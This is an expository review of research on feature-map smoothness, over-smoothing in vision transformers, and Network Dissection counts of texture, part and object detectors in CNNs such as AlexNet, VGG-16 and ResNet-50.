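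The small fully connected networks between the transformer's attention steps also amplified high frequencies, even though they process each patch separately and so cannot compare neighbours. A non-linear function applied at every position can sharpen differences without any spatial filter, much as a ReLU turns a gradual change into a sudden one. Some of the roughness in ResNet may therefore come from its ReLUs rather than its convolutions.

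Park and Kim link these spectra to texture bias. Random high-frequency noise reduced the ResNet's accuracy most, while low-frequency noise did more harm to the transformer. They associate high frequencies with texture and low frequencies with shape, and infer that convolution biases a network towards texture and attention biases it towards shape. This association is loose, because a zebra's broad stripes are a texture with a fairly low frequency, and the sharp outline of an animal contains high frequencies. Hermann and colleagues also found that, contrary to this inference, replacing convolution with attention slightly lowered a network's shape score.

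### Orderness during training

Ghosh and colleagues tracked the orderness of feature maps throughout training in small networks with 64 channels per layer. The networks had three convolutional layers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and four for CIFAR-10.

Orderness rose in all the layers at the start of training and then fell, with the largest fall in the last layer. Accuracy on new images improved steadily only after the fall began. The initial rise surprised Ghosh and colleagues, who had expected training to produce more abstract features from the start. They interpret the later fall as a sign that the network was learning abstract features with little spatial redundancy, meaning that one cell's value is hard to estimate from its neighbours.

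Each layer's stride stays the same during training, so the unit of distance cannot explain the rise and fall. Training can therefore make the same map smoother and then rougher. It is less certain whether low orderness indicates abstraction, because a digit detector with one strong response would have low orderness, but so would a channel that responded at random.

Comparisons between depths are harder to interpret. After training on MNIST, the last convolutional layer's output had an average orderness of 0.35 in networks with one convolutional layer and 0.08, close to what shuffled numbers would give, in networks with two. But the researchers measured these maps after pooling, so neighbouring cells were 2 pixels apart in the first case and 4 in the second.

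The images themselves also have less order at larger distances. When Ghosh and colleagues averaged the pixels in each block of an image and compared the blocks, orderness was much lower for the largest blocks than for the smallest in all three datasets. In trained networks, the orderness of the maps at depths 1, 2 and 3 correlated with that of images averaged over blocks 2, 4 and 6 pixels wide. Part of the fall in orderness with depth may therefore come from sampling the image at wider intervals.

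To change the order in the images directly, the researchers swapped randomly chosen blocks of the MNIST digits. Sixty swaps per image reduced the orderness of the last layer from 0.35 to 0.16 in networks with one convolutional layer, and from 0.08 to 0.04 in networks with two. The swaps also made extra layers less useful. Adding a second convolutional layer lowered the error rate by 0.42 percentage points on intact digits, but by only 0.18 points on scrambled ones. Adding a third lowered it by 0.15 points on intact digits and raised it by 0.09 points on scrambled ones.

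These experiments are good evidence that a feature map's smoothness depends on both the images and the training, but they are weak evidence about networks such as VGG-16 because MNIST digits are so small. Each digit is 28 pixels wide, so three rounds of pooling reduce it to about 3 by 3 cells, which leaves few pairs of cells to compare.

### Why the first layer removes correlation

Natural images are already smooth. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) reports that the variance of images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, is heavily concentrated at low frequencies and declines roughly as a power of frequency. It also found that networks trained on such images are usually most sensitive to low frequencies. A layer that copied a photograph would have smooth maps, so a smooth map is evidence about the network only if it is smoother than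 the input.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, made this comparison at fixed distances in pixels. In CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the correlation between the colours of two pixels 10 pixels apart was above 0.5. The correlation was almost the same after a first layer of 64 random filters, but only about 0.2 after a trained first layer. The trained layer's maps are therefore less smooth than the original image, and a change in stride cannot explain the difference.

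Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss are evidence against the obvious explanation, that removing redundant information helps the network to recognise objects. They fixed the first layer of VGG networks at random weights and trained only the later layers, and for deep networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. They also trained networks on random labels, for which no kind of filter should be especially useful. The first layer still developed almost the same sensitivity to each frequency as it did with true labels, with a correlation of at least 0.90 on each of three datasets.

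Chowers and Weiss attribute the effect to gradient descent on correlated images. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer and no ReLUs, which averages its responses over all positions. They assumed that the labels are uncorrelated with any single pattern in the image patches, which is nearly true of CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. If a pattern has a typical amplitude of λ in the patches, their formula implies that its amplitude in the layer's output after t training steps is proportional to

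1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t

where η is the learning rate and the initial weights are close to zero. Suppose a coarse pattern has ten times the amplitude of a fine one, with values of ηλ² of 0.5 and 0.005:

| Training steps | Coarse pattern in the output | Fine pattern in the output | Ratio of coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.049 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 2.5 |
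| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.0 |

The ratio in the image is 10. Early in training, the coarse pattern makes up an even larger share of the output, so the output is smoother than the image. The fine pattern's share then grows, and the output becomes rougher than the image. If training continued indefinitely, all patterns would have equal amplitude and responses at different positions would be uncorrelated, which engineers call whitening. Training of real networks stops well before that point, which is consistent with the remaining correlation of 0.2.

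The formula might also explain why orderness rises and then falls in the small networks, at least in their first layer. It doesn't cover deeper layers, whose inputs also change during training. Tomasini and colleagues found that training on ImageNet smooths the filters in VGG's later layers. If the same is true of ResNet, its rougher maps must have another cause, such as its ReLUs, its subsampling or the way it combines channels.

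### Smoothness from the architecture alone

Feature maps can have some smoothness even when the input has none. If a filter with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ slides along a row of independent random numbers with variance σ², neighbouring outputs share two of their three inputs, and their covariance is

(w₁w₂ + w₂w₃)σ²

If a filter with three weights of 1 is applied to independent noise with variance σ², each output has a variance of 3σ² and neighboring outputs have a covariance of 2σ², so their correlation is 2/3. With weights of 1, −1 and 1, the correlation is −2/3, and the output is rougher than the noise.

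Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, derived this covariance and then fed random noise to untrained networks. Neighbouring responses were more strongly related in a network with five convolutional layers than in one with a single layer, and the relation extended further. The claim that maps become smoother with depth therefore fits these untrained networks better than the trained ResNet. Overlapping receptive fields do make maps smoother, as expected, but training can outweigh this effect.

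Smoothing the maps more than training does can improve accuracy. Park and Kim inserted a layer that limits large responses and averages 2 by 2 blocks of cells before each subsampling step. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and from 67.6% to 71.7% for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. This result, like the finding that blurring makes networks more stable under shifts, suggests that ordinary training leaves the maps rougher than is best for classification.

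### Over-smoothing in vision transformers

Vision transformers allow a comparison without most of these complications. A standard one represents each image patch by a list of numbers and keeps the same grid of patches in every layer, so one grid cell corresponds to the same number of pixels throughout the network.

Self-attention replaces each patch's representation with a weighted average of all the patches' representations, then applies a learned transformation. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose an image has two patches with values of 0 and 10, and each average uses a weight of 0.8 for the patch itself and 0.2 for the other. Without the transformation, one attention step turns the values into 2 and 8, and the next turns them into 3.2 and 6.8. After ten steps they differ by only 0.06.

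Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that repeated averaging of this kind eventually leaves only the mean, whatever the positive weights are. Researchers call the loss of differences between patches over-smoothing. It differs from map smoothness because the "high-frequency" part in this theory is everything except the average over all patches, so shuffling the patches would not change its size. A map with one value across a dog and another across the background has a large high-frequency part by this definition, even though nearly all neighbouring cells are identical.

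Skip connections slow the smoothing. If the transformer adds the original values of 0 and 10 to the averaged values of 2 and 8, it gets 2 and 18. The difference grows from 10 to 16, but relative to the mean it shrinks, from 2 times to 1.6 times. Wang and colleagues argue that this relative loss is inevitable as depth increases. They also found that amplifying the differences between patches raised the accuracy of several transformers by up to 1.1%.

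Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that oversmoothing is not inevitable, because the learned transformation can reverse it. If the transformation multiplies the averaged values by −0.5 before the addition, 0 and 10 become −1 and 6. The difference is now 2.8 times the mean, up from 2, so the patches have become less alike relative to their mean. The proof covers a simplified transformer that uses the same weights in every layer and has no fully connected networks between attention steps.

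Measurements of complete transformers support the idea that the outcome can vary. Dovonon and colleagues found that patches became more alike with depth in four transformers trained on ImageNet, but less alike in one trained on CIFAR images. Park and Kim found that attention increased high frequencies in the early layers but reduced them in most others. Even so, papers on transformers still often assume over-smoothing. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) treats it as an established problem and lists several remedies, including adding convolutional layers. That remedy would be unlikely to help if convolution reliably made feature maps smoother.

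### Smooth regions in DINOv2

The patch representations of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, look spatially smooth. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied how they vary across individual photographs. DINOv2 represents each of an image's 256 patches with 768 numbers. For each image, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which these representations vary most, and displayed each patch's position along them as amounts of red, green and blue. The colours changed gradually within objects, and many of the larger changes followed the objects' outlines.

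Position could have explained this. A transformer receives a code for each patch's location, and if neighbouring patches have similar codes, their representations might be similar whatever the patches show. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's exact location from its representation. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate up to layer 8, after which their accuracy fell sharply. By the final layers, the remaining position information occupied only two dimensions. When Fel and colleagues removed the position information, the coloured maps still had connected regions that followed objects.

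The smoothness therefore doesn't come from position codes alone, but it could come from the photographs. Two neighbouring patches of a dog's back look alike, so almost any reasonable description of them would be similar. Displaying the maps with principal component analysis also favours broad regions, because the method selects the directions with the greatest variation, and large areas usually account for most of the variation in natural images. Rougher variation could remain in the other 765 dimensions. Fel and colleagues judged the maps mainly by eye, and computing orderness or a spectrum over all the dimensions would be a stronger test.

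Fel and colleagues suggest that the smoothness comes from DINOv2's training. One objective trains the network to match a second network's description of the whole image, and another trains it to predict the description of hidden patches. Both descriptions use a set of 128,000 learned prototypes. The researchers propose that patch representations are mixtures of a smaller number of typical examples, so the representations would vary smoothly across an object if the mixture changed gradually. Predicting a hidden patch from those around it may also encourage neighbouring patches to have similar representations, although a sharp boundary can be just as predictable as an even surface.

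DINOv2 develops smooth regions without a stack of small sliding filters, while a ResNet made almost entirely of such filters develops rougher maps. Convolution is therefore neither necessary for smooth maps nor enough to produce them. In small convolutional networks, training makes the maps smoother and then rougher while the architecture stays fixed, so training clearly matters. It is less clear how much of DINOv2's smoothness comes from its training objectives, because it also differs from the ResNet in architecture and training images. Training the same transformer on the same photographs, once with class labels and once with DINOv2's objectives, would isolate the effect of the objectives.

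## Which layers contain texture and part detectors

A layer's stability under small shifts and the smoothness of its maps don't reliably show what its units detect. Researchers instead count texture and part detectors in each layer by comparing the units' responses with labelled images. In the best-known counts, for AlexNet, texture detectors make up a similar share of the units in each of the first four convolutional layers and a much smaller share in the fifth. Part detectors first appear in the third layer and remain uncommon. These numbers depend heavily on how a detector is defined, and some critics doubt that the units detect objects at all.

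### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Network Dissection tests how well a unit's strongest responses outline a concept that people have labelled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Run every image in the Broden collection through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's responses exceed, counting all positions in all images.
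3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled area by the number in either. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The pixel counts in step 4 are totals over all images that have a label of the same category as the concept.

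Suppose the images contain 10,000 pixels in total, so the mask has 50. Wheels cover 150 pixels and black areas cover 1,000. If 40 of the mask's pixels are on wheels and all 50 are on black areas, the scores are

IoU(wheel) = 40 / (50 + 150 − 40) = 0.25

IoU(black) = 50 / (50 + 1,000 − 50) = 0.05

The unit therefore counts as a wheel detector, although a fifth of its mask lies outside the wheels and all of it lies inside the black areas.

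The cut-off is lenient. The unit would still pass with only 8 of its 50 pixels on wheels, because its score would be 8/192, or 0.042. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as low and unexplained, and points out that even the best examples reach only about 30% overlap. A randomly placed mask, however, would have less than one pixel on a wheel and a score below 0.004. In this example, a score of 0.04 is therefore good evidence that the unit's responses are related to wheels, but not that the unit detects them reliably.

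*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This doesn't show whether the balance between textures and parts would also stay the same.

### Texture, part and object units in AlexNet

The usual layer-by-layer counts are for a version of AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They are not for the ImageNet version, which the same researchers also studied. Bau and colleagues report the same totals and specify Places205.

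The counts include only units that people could also interpret. Raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly and described what the patches had in common, and other raters checked the descriptions. The percentages below are shares of all units in the layer, including those without an agreed description.

| Layer | Units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
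| conv1 | 96 | 36 (38%) | 19 (20%) | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 (18%) | 53 (21%) | 0 | 22 (9%) |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 (11%) | 64 (17%) | 13 (3%) | 109 (28%) |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 (5%) | 72 (19%) | 17 (4%) | 127 (33%) |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 (5%) | 23 (9%) | 16 (6%) | 114 (45%) |

The remaining interpretable units matched materials or scenes.

In these numbers, texture detectors are spread through the network rather than concentrated in the early layers. Conv4 has nearly four times as many as conv1, and they make up 17% to 21% of each layer until conv5, where they fall to 9%. Colour detectors are much more concentrated in the early layers. Part detectors appear later than texture detectors, but they never make up more than about 6% of a layer. The largest change with depth is the increase in object detectors.

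The texture labels are also less reliable than the others. When raters judged whether each automatic label described the unit's patches, they accepted 75% of both the part labels and the object labels in conv5, but only 39% of the texture labels. Correcting for this leaves about 9 texture units and 12 part units in conv5. The same correction leaves about 39 texture units and 12 part units in conv4, so textures still clearly outnumber parts there.

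Some of the rejected labels are understandable. For example, one conv4 unit received the label "chequered", while people called it a window detector. Rows of windows on a façade form a chequered pattern, so we can't tell from the label alone what the unit responds to.

Other labelling methods give a similar order. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports relatively more texture and colour concepts in the lower layers of a ResNet-50 and more objects and animals in the higher ones. The last layer had 146 units for dogs.

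*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled units in four vision transformers without using outlines. It matched the images that excited each unit most to the closest of 20,000 common English words, using a network trained to match images with text. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, but some remained in the last layer.

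Transformers are not limited to small receptive fields in their early layers, so this order does not require fields that widen gradually, although widening fields may help produce it in convolutional networks. The study does not show when parts appear, because Dorszewski and colleagues had no separate category for them.

### Objects in scenes and parts in objects

AlexNet has many object detectors partly because it was trained on scenes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with the AlexNet design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. For each unit, online workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with only the area it responded to visible. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures,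 regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

About 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Among these units, detectors for simple elements and colours were common in the early layers of both networks, and detectors for objects and scenes were common in the later layers. The ImageNet network had more part detectors than the Places network, and their share was highest around conv4 rather than in the last layer. The Places network had more object detectors, although it was trained without object labels.

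Scale may explain some of this difference. Zhou and colleagues measured the area each unit actually uses by covering small squares of an image and recording how much the response changed. After the last pooling layer, the area was about 70 pixels wide in both networks, compared with a theoretical width of 195. That may be enough to cover a whole lamp in a photograph of a bedroom, but only the snout in a close-up of a dog. Two units that combine simpler features in much the same way could therefore count as an object detector in one network and a part detector in the other.

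A feature's role also depends on the task. A lamp helps identify a bedroom, just as a snout helps identify a dog. The Places network has few part detectors if "part" means a component of an object, as in the standard account, but many more than its counts suggest if "part" means a component of whatever the network has to recognise.

The training task can also change how many texture detectors the last convolutional layer contains. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* compares networks trained without human labels, for example by predicting missing colours or tracking objects in videos. Nearly all of them used AlexNet or a close variant. Their last convolutional layers contained many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The researchers suggest that textures may be enough for some of these tasks. A layer's depth therefore doesn't determine what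 it detects, even within the same architecture.

During training on Places, units in conv5 generally did not become texture detectors before they became object or part detectors. This is evidence against the idea that a single unit first detects a texture and then refines it into a part, though conv5 units may still combine textures from earlier layers.

### Parts and objects in VGG-16

In a VGG-16 trained on Places, the variety of parts peaks slightly before the variety of objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted how many different concepts had at least one matching unit:

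| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of part concepts peaks at conv5_1, and the number of object concepts peaks two layers later. This fits a network that first detects parts and then combines them into objects. But the number of part concepts falls only from 25 to 22, so the later layer adds many object concepts while keeping most of the part concepts. The order of the peaks alone cannot show that the object units take their input from the part units.

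The counts are not directly comparable with those for AlexNet. Bau and colleagues counted concepts instead of units, used the top 1% of responses instead of the top 0.5%, and obtained the labels from another neural network. They also had no texture category, so a texture detector could only match another kind of concept or remain unlabelled.

Their definition of a part was also unusually broad. They counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of each of the 335 object classes as parts, and these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels. The top half of a bed isn't a component with its own name, so the count at conv5_1 may include few semantic parts in the usual sense.

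### Searching for detectors of particular parts

Another approach is to start from a list of parts and look for units that detect them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this for 105 parts, measuring detection by average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector scores highly if it finds most examples of the part and seldom responds elsewhere. The table gives the score of the best single unit in each layer of AlexNet.

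| Part | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Average of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |

The average rises with depth, but the layer with the best detectors varies by part. Heads are easiest to find in conv5, wheels in conv4, and cats' eyes in conv2 and conv3. The scores for eyes are low, but their early peak agrees with the eye detectors that Olah and his colleagues found in an early layer of InceptionV1. Small parts may need less depth and a narrower receptive field.

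A unit in conv1 receives input from only 11 by 11 pixels, far too few to cover most wheels. It still scored 14.2 because the researchers tested it only inside the outlines of bicycles and trained a correction that predicted the wheel's size and position. Because the units received this help, the increase in score from one layer to the next is more informative than the score itself.

Combining units raised the average from 19.0 to 24.2 in conv5, but only from 9.0 to 9.6 in conv1. The 34 parts counted as having a reasonably reliable detector were those whose best combination in conv5 scored more than 30. 71 parts passed a weaker test, which required only that a combination find more than half the examples of a part. Many combinations evidently respond to the part but also to many other things.

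In a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, the average for the best combinations barely changed with depth, from 17.5 in conv3 to 18.1 in conv5. In a VGG-16 trained to detect objects, the average rose from 12.9 in conv3_3 to 26.1 in conv5_3. Later layers become better at detecting parts mainly when parts are useful for the task.

The researchers asked people what each conv5 unit responded to within each class of object. About 18 of the 256 units per class (7%) matched a semantic part. Another 3% responded to a background such as grass, and 10% to something else, including colours, textures, fragments of parts and groups of parts. The annotators found no consistent theme in 78%. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

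Only about four of these 18 part detectors were among the nine or so discriminative units for their class, the units whose removal lowered the class score unusually far. About 30% of the discriminative units responded to other consistent features, mostly fragments or groups of parts. A network can therefore depend on local structure without dividing an object into the parts that people name.

### Estimating shape and texture in each layer

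Counts of labelled units omit overall shape, because Broden has no labels for it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how strongly each layer represents shape and texture without labelling individual units. They started with photographs of single objects and used style transfer to make five versions of each, with different textures. Any two versions of one photograph share a shape but not a texture, and the reverse is true of photographs of different kinds of object given the same texture.

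For each unit, they correlated the responses to the first and second images across many such pairs. A unit that depends only on texture should give similar responses to two images with the same texture, whatever they show. Adding up the correlations over a layer's units gives one score for shape and another for texture. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

share of factor k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_baseline))

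The baseline score depends on the number of units. Its share covers everything else in the representation.

The first table gives results for ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on stylised ones, or on both and then again on ordinary ones.

| Stage | Shape: ordinary | Shape: stylised | Shape: both | Texture: ordinary | Texture: stylised | Texture: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
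| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 31.2% |

The second table covers AlexNet, including its pooling layers and two of its fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7.

| Layer | Shape: ordinary | Shape: stylised | Texture: ordinary | Texture: stylised |
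|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17.0% | 16.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% |
| pool1 | 19.0% | 18.8% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| conv2 | 20.7% | 21.1% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| pool2 | 20.7% | 21.1% | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| conv3 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| conv4 | 21.2% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| conv5 | 21.3% | 25.2% | 24.5% | 21.0% |
| pool3 | 21.7% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
| fc6 | 18.8% | 24.5% | 28.7% | 21.9% |
| fc7 | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 21.5% |

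With ordinary training, texture's share declines through the convolutional layers of both networks but stays larger than shape's. In ResNet-50's last stage, it is still about twice shape's share. In AlexNet, it rises again in the fully connected layers, which agrees with the earlier finding that shape becomes harder to recover there. Training on stylised images gives shape the larger share in the later layers but hardly changes the early ones. The amount of texture in late layers therefore depends partly on the training images.

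Softmax gives every factor a positive share, so the shares are not percentages of units. With scores of 0 for shape and 1 for both texture and the baseline, shape would still receive 16%. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches has a shape share of 13%, although such a patch can hardly contain an object's outline. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline, and they consider comparisons between networks more reliable.

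"Shape" here also means the silhouette of the whole object. A unit that detects snouts wherever they appear is a part detector, but it may carry little information about the silhouette. The estimates therefore don't measure how many part detectors late layers contain, although they can show that those layers retain texture.

Silhouettes can be recovered from quite early layers. Islam and colleagues trained a small layer to separate objects from the background using the responses of one ResNet-50 stage at a time. Its average IoU was 52.7% with stage 2 and 70.6% with stage 5. When it also had to name the object at each pixel, the score rose from 6.4% with stage 2 to 50.9% with stage 5. Later stages add far more information about what the object is than about where its outline lies.

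### Whether object detectors also respond to other things

A unit can respond most strongly to images of one concept and still be a poor detector of it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 1199 in fc6 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it passes the 75% test that Zhou and colleagues used. But the collection contained 1,241 correctly classified images of monarch butterflies. Only 5% of them were among the unit's top 60, and 72 images produced no response.

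A lower threshold includes more butterflies but also many other images. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, more than 99% of the images above it did not show butterflies. The units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 had similar problems. They responded more strongly to buses on average, but none reached the 75% standard, and the 60 images that most strongly activated one of them included no buses.

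The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because monarch butterflies made up only about 0.17% of the 721,536 images. Even a unit that responded to every butterfly and to just 1% of the other images would respond to 1,241 butterflies and about 7,200 other images. The butterflies that the unit misses are a more serious problem, because the share it misses doesn't depend on how rare butterflies are.

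The same arithmetic explains why supporters can describe a similar unit as a success. Bau and colleagues found a unit in VGG-16 that distinguished aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and its accuracy on everything else. Two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are aeroplanes, so if the unit is equally accurate on both groups, a sample of one image per class would give about 2 correct detections and 144 false alarms. The unit therefore carries a good deal of information about aeroplanes even though nearly all the images that activate it show something else.

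Supporters also reply that removing such units damages recognition of specific classes. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in conv5_3 of their VGG-16 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a given class. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how setting units to zero, without retraining, affects accuracy in telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

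| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

On average across all classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units important to several classes also tended to match a labelled concept better.

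This is strong evidence that the network uses these units, but it doesn't establish that their labels are right. The researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy, not by what they detect. A "tree" unit that responded to any leafy texture would also help to recognise ski resorts, and removing it would lower accuracy by a similar amount. Discussing an earlier removal experiment, Gale and colleagues accept that selective units matter more for the matching category, but think the units respond to unknown features that are only weakly associated with it.

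Removing units by type is a more direct test, but the result is less clear. Islam and colleagues removed 300 units from ResNet-50's last stage, choosing those most closely associated with shape, with texture or with neither. The score for naming the object at each pixel fell from 50.9% to 38.0% without the shape units, 37.6% without the texture units and 40.0% without the units associated with neither. In this ordinarily trained network, the task depended on all three groups to a similar degree.

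### Thresholds, vocabulary and single units

The threshold in Network Dissection affects whether a unit appears to detect a texture or an object. In the wheel example, suppose a lower threshold expands the mask from 50 pixels to 500, all on black areas and 130 on wheels. The IoU for wheels is still 130/520, or 0.25, but the IoU for black rises to 500/1,000, or 0.5, so the unit now counts as a colour detector. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes a real unit like this, which matches horses in its strongest responses and brown across a wider range of responses. The researchers prefer the strict threshold because it shows what distinguishes one unit from another.

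Using only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses leaves out most of its activity. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's responses into several ranges and found a description for each range. Different ranges favoured different categories of label. They also found that networks use more than the highest range when they classify images. A count based on the top 0.5% may therefore list a unit as an object detector when most of its responses follow a colour or texture.

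The vocabulary can have a similar effect. Broden has 584 object labels and 234 part labels but only 47 texture labels, so a unit has far more chances to match an object than a texture. A unit that detects the corner of a room has no suitable label. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to count as a detector.

Finally, all these counts depend on looking at units one at a time. Network Dissection tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 with random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This shows that the original units are unusually easy to interpret, and that the count of detectors can fall sharply even when a layer keeps all its information.

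The fall in texture units between conv4 and conv5 could have the same cause. Network Dissection finds that their share drops from 19% to 9%, but Islam and colleagues add up correlations over all units and find that texture declines only from 25.8% to 24.5%. The comparison is rough because the two networks were trained on different images, but conv5 may represent almost as much texture as conv4 and spread it over more units.
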